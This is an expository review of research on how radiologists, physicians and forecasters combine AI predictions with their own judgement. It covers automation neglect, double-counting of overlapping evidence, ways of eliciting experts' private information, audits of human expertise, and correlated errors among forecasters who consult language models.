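| Second | 33 | 60 patients each, all seen in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions | Radiologists may remember a case |
| Third | 35 | 50 patients each, first without the AI and then with it | A second look may change the answer by itself |

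The weakness of the second design seems to have had little effect on the results. Radiologists' assessments moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

All participants received information about CheXpert's accuracy and saw its predictions for fifty example X-rays. They could not start until they correctly answered a question about whether the algorithm used the clinical history, so they knew its predictions were based on the X-ray alone. Some could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to their results, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes.

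The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced this gap by about 4 points, or 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their probabilities were an average of 22.6 points from the panel's answer (0% or 100%) with the X-ray alone, and seeing the AI's predictions increased that distance by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. An average improvement of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

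This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, most of whom would have matched the panel better by copying the AI's predictions. But that ranking depends on the answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues scored everyone against the pooled judgements of the other participants, the AI ranked between the 43rd and 48th percentiles. This key may be unfair to the AI, since it contains the shared errors of people who were reading without it. By the same key, seeing the predictions made radiologists' errors 0.8 to 1.9 points larger. When the key was the five specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, seeing the predictions made errors 0.6 points smaller. The average benefit was not large under any of these keys.

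### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to say much about them.

Average distance from the panel's answer is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it can reward probabilities that are too extreme. If 30% of similar patients have a disease, a radiologist who reports 30% for all of them has an average error of 42 points, while one who reports 0% has an average error of 30. Some of the gain from confident negative predictions could therefore come from radiologists reporting lower probabilities that were no better justified. The evidence of harm from mid-range predictions is stronger, because radiologists also made more wrong decisions about treatment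 or follow-up in those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because rereading the same X-ray without any AI could produce a similar pattern. Most patients did not have the findings, so a confident "absent" was usually right and a probability near 50% was usually too high. On a second reading, a confident radiologist would sometimes give a higher probability, which would look like harm, and an uncertain one would sometimes give a lower probability, which would look like help. The comparison by AI prediction avoids this problem because the AI's output for an image did not vary.

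### Estimating the weights

To estimate *b* and *d*, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what a radiologist should have concluded from their own reading and the AI's prediction. They trained a machine-learning model on the unaided readings to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's probabilities and the AI's. They then compared the model's output with what the same radiologist reported after seeing the AI's prediction. Only the second and third designs provide both unaided and aided readings, so the estimates come from 68 radiologists, 33 of whom worked for one Vietnamese hospital group.

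The table gives the results for three versions of the model. The last column measures how badly each version fits the data, so lower is better.

| Radiologist in the model | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits far better than the other two, which is the main statistical evidence that radiologists double-counted the image. In all three, *b* is well below *d*, which shows automation neglect.

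With these weights, the two mistakes partly cancel out. In the pneumonia example, the correct answer was 75%, and double-counting at full weight gave 90%. A radiologist with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 would finish at 78%, close to the correct answer. If the model's evidence had been entirely new, she would still have finished at 78%, but the correct answer would have been 90%.

The same weights may explain why predictions in the middle of the range do harm. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and the radiologist and the AI both put this patient at 30% because of the same faint shadow. She should stay at 30%, since the AI's prediction gives her no new evidence. But if the AI's probabilities are accurate, a prediction of 30% is about 2.4 times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. She therefore treats it as further evidence, counting the shadow twice, and rises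 to 37%. Most such patients do not have the finding, so the change usually takes her further from the truth. When the AI gives 3%, double-counting lowers her estimate, which usually brings it closer to the truth.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the unaided readings into three groups, according to how double-counting would affect the radiologist. The next table shows how many percentage points the AI added to or removed from the average error in each group, and the change that three models predict. Negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

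| Effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Observed | Correct combination | Underweighting only | Underweighting and double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Only the model with both mistakes predicts that the AI would make radiologists less accurate in the last group, as it did. It is less accurate about the size of the effects, and in the first group it predicts about a fifth of the observed gain. Some of the remaining gain may again come from reading a case twice, since the radiologist's first answer helped determine the reading's group.

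Another theory is that radiologists raise their probability estimates when the AI's are higher but are reluctant to lower them when the AI's are lower, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed disease. At the extreme, they would always report the larger of the two probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues reject this rule because, on average, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. A weaker reluctance could still have contributed.

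### How secure the estimates are

The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, although the panel found the abnormality in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who overestimates probabilities can appear to ignore an AI that gives lower ones. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for such errors, the version with double-counting still fitted best, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. With this correction, the radiologists seem to discount both sources by about the same amount.

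A low *b* is also hard to interpret when the AI's evidence overlaps with the expert's, because the correct weight is 1 only for the part that is new. Suppose a disease is present in half of all cases, and two equally accurate readings have normally distributed errors with a correlation of *r*. If each likelihood ratio comes from all patients, the correct weight on each reading is 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 0.5, an expert with *b* = 0.67 would be allowing for the overlap correctly on average. The first estimate of 0.26 is far below that, but 0.60 is not. Still, the corrected figures do not mean that the radiologists handled the overlap well, because they made more wrong decisions when the AI was uncertain, which would not have happened if they had combined the evidence correctly.

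The corrections also affect how much accuracy the radiologists seem to have lost. Weighting the table by the share of readings implies that a correct combination would have reduced the average error by almost 8 points, or about a third. But part of that reduction comes from correcting probabilities that were too high to begin with, which does not require an AI. The best combination scored only 0.03 higher than the AI alone on the accuracy scale from 0.5 to 1, which depends only on how well someone ranks the cases.

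Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in July 2023 as a working paper without peer review. They had registered their plans for the experiment in advance, but not the procedure for estimating and choosing between the models of updating.

### Why experts can follow the AI and still underweight it

The radiologists moved towards the AI but still gave it too little weight. For example, the radiologist who starts at 20% should go to 60% after new evidence from the AI. With the first estimates of *b* and *d*, she would go to only 32%, less than a third of the way.

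She could also make an error by following the AI. If she started at 45% and the same evidence was misleading, she would finish at 57% and might order a treatment she would otherwise have withheld. Experts who adopt planted errors therefore do not necessarily give the AI too much weight in general.

Automation neglect can arise because an expert overvalues her own evidence or undervalues the AI's. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, a co-author of the experiment, said the radiologists' problem was almost entirely that they undervalued the AI's evidence. Their *d* was close to 1, so they gave their own readings roughly the right weight. Moehring attributed this to long practice in judging X-rays, from which they had not learned how much to trust an AI.

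Moehring and other colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where people used an AI's probability estimates to help judge whether statements were true. Participants sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%, and when it was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. Most of their error came from overconfidence in their own information. These fact-checkers therefore needed training in how unreliable their own judgement was, unlike the radiologists, who needed to learn how reliable the AI was.

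Estimates of both weights varied from one radiologist to another, and 48% of participants became more accurate on average with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

The radiologists also received a probability from an image classifier, so researchers can compare their conclusions with a Bayesian benchmark. Moehring told Krass that generative AI has no such natural benchmark, which makes it harder to tell whether people use it well. A doctor who reads a language model's reasoning may also double-count evidence, but researchers would struggle to calculate what she should have concluded.

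### When an informative prediction makes decisions worse

Agarwal and colleagues found harm in some cases and gains in others. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which whether the AI helps an expert overall depends on how much its evidence overlaps with hers and how good the AI is.

How useful a prediction is to an expert who uses it perfectly depends on what the expert already knows, and it can be much more useful than the prediction alone. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a rare disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise it to 83%.

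If the AI had only repeated the doctor's reasoning, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook that flag for an independent opinion would put the probability at 83%. In the pneumonia example, the same mistake moved the radiologist's estimate by only 15 percentage points.

The gain from showing an expert a prediction is its value to a perfect user minus a penalty for using it wrongly. Amin and colleagues prove this for several common measures of error, including squared error. To calculate the value and the penalty, they treat evidence as a large pool of small, independent clues about some quantity. The expert and the AI each have some of these clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has.

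Let *h* be the precision of the expert's evidence, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, and let *a* be the precision of the AI's. Let *c* be the precision of background knowledge, such as the average for all patients. An expert working alone has an average squared error of 1/(*c* + *h*), and the AI alone has 1/(*c* + *a*). An expert who knows how accurate the AI is but ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

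1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *c* + *h* + *a*

The first term is her error if the evidence really were separate. The second is the error added by the overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Comparing this with the expert's error when she works alone shows when the AI helps. If less than half of its evidence overlaps with hers, she always benefits, even though she double-counts. If more than half overlaps, she benefits only when

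*a* > (2λ − 1)(*c* + *h*)

Below this threshold, showing her an informative prediction makes her less accurate. The table shows the errors for *c* = *h* = 1 and an overlap of 70%, where the threshold is 0.8.

| Precision of the AI | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert who double-counts | Perfect combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
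| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.477 | 0.442 |

In the first row, the AI's prediction could reduce the expert's error by 0.011 if she used it perfectly, but her misuse adds 0.025, so she would do better without it. In the second row, she does better with the AI than either of them does alone. In the third, the AI helps her, but its prediction alone is more accurate than the one she makes with its help.

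For these values of *c* and *h*, the middle stage disappears once the overlap exceeds 75%, because an expert who double-counts can then never beat both the AI and her own unaided judgement. The best choice switches directly from the expert alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes more accurate than she is.

The expert in this theory gives the AI the full weight its accuracy would deserve if its evidence were separate from hers. The radiologists in the experiment seem to have given it less. By the same calculation, a weak AI helps an expert who multiplies the full weight by *b* whenever *b* is less than 2(1 − λ). An expert with *b* = 0.26 would benefit from a weak AI unless the overlap exceeded 87%. In the first row of the table, her error would be 0.491 instead of 0.514. Underweighting the AI would protect her from most of the harm of double-counting, which may help explain why the radiologists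 were not less accurate on average.

For the same reason, persuading experts to trust an AI more could make their predictions worse if they still double-count. With an overlap of 70% and an AI exactly as accurate as the expert, increasing *b* from 0.26 to 1 would raise her error from 0.476 to 0.489. With an overlap of 20%, it would reduce her error from 0.425 to 0.378. A hospital would need to know the overlap to tell whether such training would help.

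Nobody has yet measured λ for the Stanford cases. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay about the same as an AI improves, as long as it draws on the same kind of data. A better classifier of chest X-rays would find more clues in the image, but the radiologist would have noticed roughly the same proportion of them as before. The overlap could change if the AI gained access to new data, such as the clinical history, or if radiologists began to concentrate on other evidence.

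Amin and colleagues also conclude that the AI alone will inevitably become the best option if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting. That conclusion is too strong for experts who have a lot of private information. With *c* = *h* = 1 and an overlap of only 10%, the AI's evidence would have to be almost six times as precise as the expert's before the AI did better alone than with her. In their own model, the clues available to the AI limit its precision, so it may never reach that level if much of what matters about a patient is not in its data.

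## Getting from experts information the model lacks

Experts are often bad at combining a model's prediction with their own knowledge, so a hospital may instead use an expert's judgement as an input and let an algorithm make the final prediction. This only helps if the expert reports what the model lacks in a form the algorithm can use. What she reports depends on how the hospital words the question and on what she expects the algorithm to do with her answer.

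### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict from medical records how many days each patient will stay, and the model predicts six days for one man. A nurse knows that he lives alone and has nobody to look after him, which is not in his record and usually adds three days. The hospital could ask her for a direct forecast of his stay, or ask how much to adjust the model's forecast for facts the model has not used. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call this adjustment a *private information adjustment*. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that asking for it leads to more accurate final predictions than asking for a direct forecast if people make random errors.

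If the nurse were perfectly consistent, the wording would make no difference. She would forecast nine days, and the software would subtract six and recover the three. But people who read the same record twice do not always weigh it the same way. One day she might think the record alone points to seven days and forecast ten, and another day she might think five and forecast eight. The software would infer adjustments of four days and two days, although she knows the same thing about his home both times. When she reports only the adjustment, she does not have to weigh the record, so her errors in weighing it do not affect her answer.

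The size of the benefit depends on where her errors come from. Let *v* be the variance in length of stay that comes from facts only she knows, and *n* the variance of the random error in her answer. If the software gives her answer the best possible weight, the average squared error that remains is

*vn* / (*v* + *n*)

When the expert gives a direct forecast, *n* includes her errors about both the record and the private facts, while an adjustment leaves out her errors about the record. The invented figures below assume a standard deviation of two days both for the effect of private facts on the stay and for her errors about the record. Without her, the remaining mean squared error would be 4.

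| Standard deviation of her errors about the private facts | Error with a direct forecast | Error with an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 days | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 days | 3.3 | 3.2 |

In the last row she has so little idea how much living alone matters that neither question is very useful. As Ibrahim and colleagues prove, the advantage of the adjustment grows with random error in handling the public information and shrinks with random error in handling the private information. Their controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported both predictions.

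Professionals might find the adjustment harder to give. The nurse can tell what is missing from the record, but a radiologist who looks at the same X-ray as an image classifier doesn't know which shadows the classifier has used. She could still report an adjustment for the patient's cough, because the X-ray doesn't show it. But if she also reads the image better than the classifier does, an adjustment for private facts would omit the benefit of that skill, which a direct forecast would include. The argument for adjustments is therefore strongest when the model already makes good use of its data.

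Another advantage of an adjustment is that it can be causally independent of the prediction it corrects. The nurse needs to know what kind of data the model uses, but if living alone adds about three days whatever the forecast is, she can report that without seeing the forecast.

### Naive advice weighting

In many workplaces the expert sees the model's forecast and changes it herself. She should do so only when she knows something the model does not. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) expected people to use a simpler method, which the paper calls *naive advice weighting*. People average their own forecast with the model's, giving the model the same weight in every case, whether or not they have valuable private information.

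Suppose the nurse always settles halfway between her own forecast and the model's. For a patient she knows nothing special about, the model predicts six days and her own rougher forecast is eight. She should keep the six, but she settles on seven. For another patient, the model again predicts six, but she knows of a problem at home that will add four days. She correctly forecasts ten but settles on eight. No constant weight is right for both patients, because she should follow the model for the first and her own forecast for the second. If she learned to trust the model more and moved three-quarters of the way towards it, her answers would be 6.5 and 7. The error for the first patient would fall from one day to half a day, but the error for the second would rise from two days to three.

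This habit would be hard to detect from an average weight of advice. A nurse who correctly kept the model's forecast for half her patients and correctly replaced it for the other half would have weights of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, the same as for a nurse who always goes halfway.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tests the idea in three experiments. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They were biased towards naive advice weighting, or averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Another experiment tested "feature transparency", which means telling people what information the algorithm uses, even if they can't see how it uses it. Participants became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm, and their error fell by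 25%. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards changing the forecast only for private information, which reduced error by 34%.

The two reductions come from separate experiments, so comparing them does not reliably show how much better the more directive remedy is. Both remedies also suit tasks in which experts can easily recognise their private information. A doctor who sees a list of a risk score's nine inputs can tell at once that the score does not include her patient's medication. But if an image classifier's only input is the X-ray, she cannot tell from that alone which features of the image the classifier missed.

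Feature transparency is still easy to provide, and it addresses a different problem from training people to trust algorithms. The nurse in the example needs to know that the model has no information about the patient's home, rather than to trust the model more or less.

### Strategic reporting

An expert who knows that a formula will process her report may stop reporting what she believes. Suppose the final figure is the mean of her report and the model's prediction. The model gives a patient a 40% risk, and a doctor who has taken this and everything else into account believes that the risk is 60%. If she reports 60, the final figure will be 50. To obtain 60 she must report 80, because (80 + 40)/2 = 60. More generally, if *w* is the weight on her report, she must report

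model's prediction + (her belief − model's prediction) / *w*

With a weight of 0.25, this comes to 40 + 20/0.25 = 120%, which she can't enter. The most she can report is 100%, which makes the final figure 55%.

She has no reason to do this if the 60% is her unaided judgement. She may then think that the right answer, once the model's evidence is included, is about 50%, which is what the formula will produce from an honest report. She is tempted when she has already combined the model's evidence with her own judgement in her head and the software is about to combine them again.

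Exaggeration can even improve the final figure. If the software predicts 40%, the doctor's report has a weight of 0.5, and the best estimate is 60%, a doctor who reports 80% serves the patient better than one who reports 60%. But the hospital has to know which doctors exaggerate. If only half of them do, a report of 80% reflects a belief of 60% from some and 80% from others, and no single weight suits both. The doctor also has to know the formula. If the hospital raised the weight on her report to 0.8 without telling her, her 80% would produce a final figure of 72%. Her recorded 80% would also mislead anyone who later took it for her real opinion, perhaps to check her calibration.

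Asking the doctor for an adjustment removes the problem if the software adds it in full. The doctor reports +20, and the final figure is 60. But software that allows for random error will shrink adjustments. A doctor who knows that it takes off a fifth has a reason to report +25, so that 20 is added.

Researchers have proposed incentives to deal with strategic reporting. The usual approach is to pay each person for the accuracy of their own report, which makes 60 the best answer for someone who cares only about the payment. But a doctor who cares more about her patient than about the payment would still be tempted to report 80. The alternative is to pay for the accuracy of the final figure and let people exaggerate as much as they need to make it accurate.

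*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) tested this alternative for groups whose forecasts are averaged. Some members know only what everyone knows, while others, the "experts", also have private information. Because every forecast contains the shared information, a plain average gives it too much weight. Peker proves that if everyone is paid for the accuracy of the average, there are equilibria in which the experts exaggerate just enough to correct this overweighting.

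In the experiment, 321 students living in the United States each predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each student saw ten sample flips that everyone saw and ten that were private. In three of the four conditions, a computer averaged the student's prediction with those of 4, 9 or 29 artificial group members, which always predicted from the shared flips alone. These artificial members were much like a simple model with known inputs, so the task resembles that of a doctor whose report is averaged with a model's prediction.

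For example, a participant in a group of five might see six heads among the shared flips and seven among the private ones. The best estimate is 65 heads, but the four artificial members all predict 60, so the participant must predict 85 to bring the average to 65. In a group of ten, with three shared heads and six private ones, the participant would need to predict 180. The maximum is 100, so the average would still be too low.

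Participants paid for their own accuracy did not exaggerate on average. Those paid for the group's accuracy moved further towards their private flips, by an average of 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. Most moved much less than the theory predicts, and few consistently exaggerated by the predicted amount. Because people responded to the incentive to such different degrees, the software would be unable to identify who is exaggerating.

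Peker also ran an experiment with groups of ten people, one of them an expert, and compared it with a contest in which ten experts competed for a single prize. Payment for the group's accuracy significantly encouraged people to rely on what only they knew. A contest can also do this, because it encourages people to stand out, but the effect was not significant in groups this small.

The "experts" in these experiments were people who had seen ten more coin flips than the others. They knew exactly how informative their private evidence was, and in the main experiment they also knew what the artificial members would predict, whereas doctors rarely know either. It remains unclear how much professionals would exaggerate or whether payment would change that. Agarwal and colleagues left the question to later research.

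### Swapping decisions between similar patients

Before a hospital builds any of this, it needs to know whether its experts have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) proposes a test for this that does not depend on who is more accurate. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because an expert may know something important and still use the rest of the evidence badly.

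The procedure starts from pairs of patients whose recorded data are the same. Suppose a doctor admits one of them to hospital and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need treatment. No algorithm limited to the recorded data could have told them apart. She may have been lucky once, but if she is right about many such pairs and wrong about few, she must be using information that is not in the data. The procedure has five steps.

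1. For each past case, collect the features available to the algorithm, the expert's judgement and the outcome.
2. Form pairs of cases whose features are as close as possible, using each case only once.
3. Calculate the expert's total error over these pairs.
4. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, and calculate the total error again. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
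5. Find the share of the shuffled data sets in which the error is as low as in the real one. If it is very small, chance is an unlikely explanation for how well the expert's judgements fit the individual cases.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system from 2000 that uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, and no machine learning. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

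| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it | Sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians seem to have used information that the nine inputs leave out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the two numbers should have been about equal, and the chance of such a result would have been below one in a thousand. The extra information may have included the patient's medication, since blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely and the score does not include them. A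 hospital that looked only at this table would miss this and might replace the physicians with the rule in the second row.

The evidence that the physicians knew something is strong, but their decisions show only a small amount of knowledge. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have made no difference, usually because both patients were admitted. Random swapping would have added about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, so the physicians' knowledge improved accuracy by about two percentage points. They may have known more, because admitting almost everyone hides most of what a physician knows about who is at greater risk. A numerical estimate would have revealed more of it.

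When paired cases are not quite identical, the test assumes that the expert would judge them in much the same way, apart from any private information. Otherwise she could pass by responding to a small difference in haemoglobin that an algorithm could also have used. The 1,000 pairs matched exactly, but when the researchers used nearly all the patients, 265 pairs did not. Exact or close matches become rare as the number of features grows, and two chest X-rays are never the same. A hospital can then pair cases by the model's prediction alone, but a pass would show only that the expert adds something to that particular model.

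A further assumption is that the expert's decision does not influence the outcome, but in an emergency department it might. An admitted patient may receive urgent treatment that a similar patient sent home would not have been offered, which makes the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited here, because a different specialist decided on treatment and the data include patients who returned after going home. This reduces the concern but does not remove it, because the specialist sees only patients whom the emergency physician has admitted.

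Differences between hospitals could matter too. If one of the three had sicker patients and also admitted people more readily, its decisions would fit the outcomes better than chance even if its physicians knew nothing special about individual patients. Pairing only patients from the same hospital would rule this out.

### Groups of cases that models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace matched pairs with larger groups, so that the method also works for images. They call a group of cases *algorithmically indistinguishable* if no model in a chosen class can predict the outcome within it. The cases need not look alike in any ordinary sense. Formally, for every model *f* in the class,

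|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

where X stands for the model's inputs, Y for the truth, and α for a small tolerance. The covariance is close to zero when higher predictions do not go with more positive cases.

An analyst first chooses a class of models, such as a handful of existing classifiers or every decision tree up to a certain size. She then divides the cases into groups that those models can't distinguish between within each group. In each group, she checks whether the expert's judgement covaries with the truth and fits a simple regression that predicts the truth from the judgement. For a new case, she applies the regression from the group it belongs to. If the expert's judgement was unrelated to the truth in that group's past cases, the regression gives it no weight.

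Alur and colleagues prove that, within a group, this method's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, expert)², minus an allowance of 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and the expert is right about 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. Her covariance with the truth is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the guaranteed gain is 0.04 before subtracting the allowance. A model that can't tell these patients apart does best by giving each a 50% risk, for a squared error of 0.25. With the expert's answers, the regression gives each patient a risk of 70% or 30%, and the error falls to 0.21.

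The covariance can also be used to test whether the expert has information that no model in the class can supply. If the models give yes-or-no answers and some model in the class could account for everything she contributes in each group, her covariance with the truth would be at most √(α/2) in every group. With α = 0.001, the limit is about 0.022. The expert's covariance in the example is well above that, so she has such information.

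The main demonstration used eight image classifiers, taken from the leaderboard of a public competition and trained on the same chest X-rays as CheXpert. Three radiologists and the eight models judged 500 X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the reference standard. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But in 148 of the cases (29.6%), all eight models answered positive, so they could not distinguish between these patients. The three radiologists distinguished between them to some extent, correctly ruling out atelectasis in 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients without it and correctly identifying 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of those with it.

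Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists did better than every model on this group. This is true on their measure, the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. The result is less impressive as a count of correct answers. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the models, which said that all of them did, were correct for 106. The first and third radiologists were correct for 107 each, and the second for 97. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without the condition but missed 17 collapsed lungs.

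Her answers are still useful as evidence. Of the patients she called positive, 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of those she called negative. A hospital that used only the models would treat all 148 patients as having the same risk of about 72%. With her readings, it could tell which patients most needed a second look, though it would be unwise to let her negative answers override the models.

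These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so a ninth classifier might add the same thing. They may also appear to contribute more than they do, because five radiologists set the reference standard, and radiologists with similar training may share habits of judgement.

Another demonstration used a much larger class of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an "escape room" puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The researchers compared these guesses with all decision trees of up to five levels that used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages. The resulting model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Still, people's guesses helped to predict success within every group of photographs that the trees could not separate. The participants were ordinary people with at most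 twelve training examples, so adding information to a model that is given only a summary of the evidence does not require professional expertise.

Like the swapping test, this method assumes that predictions do not change outcomes. It also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and it needs enough data to find the groups, which is difficult for rich classes of models.

### Why a biased expert can pass

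Both tests check whether the expert's judgements contain useful information. An expert can provide this information and still make systematic errors, follow the displayed prediction too closely, or repeat most of the model's mistakes.

Systematic errors cancel out of the calculation. If two patients with the same features have outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, and the expert's estimates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, swapping the estimates changes the total squared error by

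2(*y*₁ − *y*₂)(*e*₁ − *e*₂)

If a doctor sets every probability ten points too high, both estimates rise by ten points and the difference between them stays the same. The covariance in the other method does not change either, so the error does not affect whether she passes.

The swapping test can miss anchoring in the same way. Suppose the model gives two patients with identical features a risk of 60%. Unaided, a doctor would put the risk at 80% for the patient who is ill and 40% for the one who is not. If she sees the prediction and moves four-fifths of the way towards it, her estimates become 64% and 56%, which is still higher for the patient who is ill. If she does this for every pair, each swap changes her error by one-fifth as much as before, so the shuffled data sets keep the same order and the test gives the same result. With yes-or-no decisions, she might now admit both patients,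 and the pair would no longer provide evidence. A doctor who defers heavily to the model could then fail the test despite knowing something useful.

An expert can also have both good and bad reasons for her decisions. A physician might sensibly admit patients who take blood thinners, but also admit those who complain most forcefully, which may not be sensible. She would pass as long as the good reason affected her accuracy more than the bad one did.

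To find out whether showing experts the prediction reduces what they contribute, a hospital would have to compare their contribution with and without it, ideally assigning cases at random. In the anchoring example, seeing the prediction would cut the covariance between the doctor's estimates and the truth, among patients with the same prediction, to a fifth of its unaided value, but she would pass the swapping test equally well either way. Software with a record that she had seen the prediction could recover what she knew by multiplying the remaining differences in her estimates by five. It could not do this reliably if she moved a different distance toward the prediction each time, or if she rounded both estimates to 60%.

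## Influenced judgements as pooled forecasts, labels and training data

Software can correct for a displayed prediction's influence only if it has a record that the expert saw the prediction. If a hospital's archive holds only the expert's final answer, people who use that answer later may take it for an independent opinion. They might average it with other experts' answers, score a model against it or train a new model on it, and the original model's influence would then affect other cases too.

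### Forecasters who consult the same model

If many forecasters consult the same model, their errors may become more alike. Each forecaster could then become more accurate while the group's average forecast became less accurate, as in the earlier example of ten experts.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, looked for this effect among 991 people from an online research platform. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for December, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of commercial flights in operation. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading language model, instructed to reason like a highly accurate forecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no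 forecasts, so the experiment did not measure how people would have done without a chatbot.

The table gives average errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The group's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

| Assistant | Individual error, all six questions | Group error, all six questions | Individual error, without Bitcoin | Group error, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
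| Older chatbot, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The result for groups depends on one question, which asked about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants may have confused this with the price of Bitcoin. The badly instructed assistant improved the group's forecasts when that question was included. When it was excluded, the assistant reduced the average individual's error by 30% but nearly doubled the group's. Shared errors could explain why the group did worse. In its own forecasts, the badly instructed model overestimated all six quantities, by 13% to 471%. People who followed it would have erred in the same direction, so taking the median would not have removed the error.

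This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers excluded the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and five questions are very few. It is also not entirely clear from their description whether the group figures are the errors of the median forecast or the medians of individual errors, which would be weaker evidence about pooling. Schoenegger and colleagues call themselves largely agnostic about the effect on groups. A later survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adds that the experiment does not isolate why individuals improved.

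Forecasters who consult different models may still share errors, because the models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the variance formula for averages, combining three such models reduces error variance about as much as combining 1.2 independent ones.

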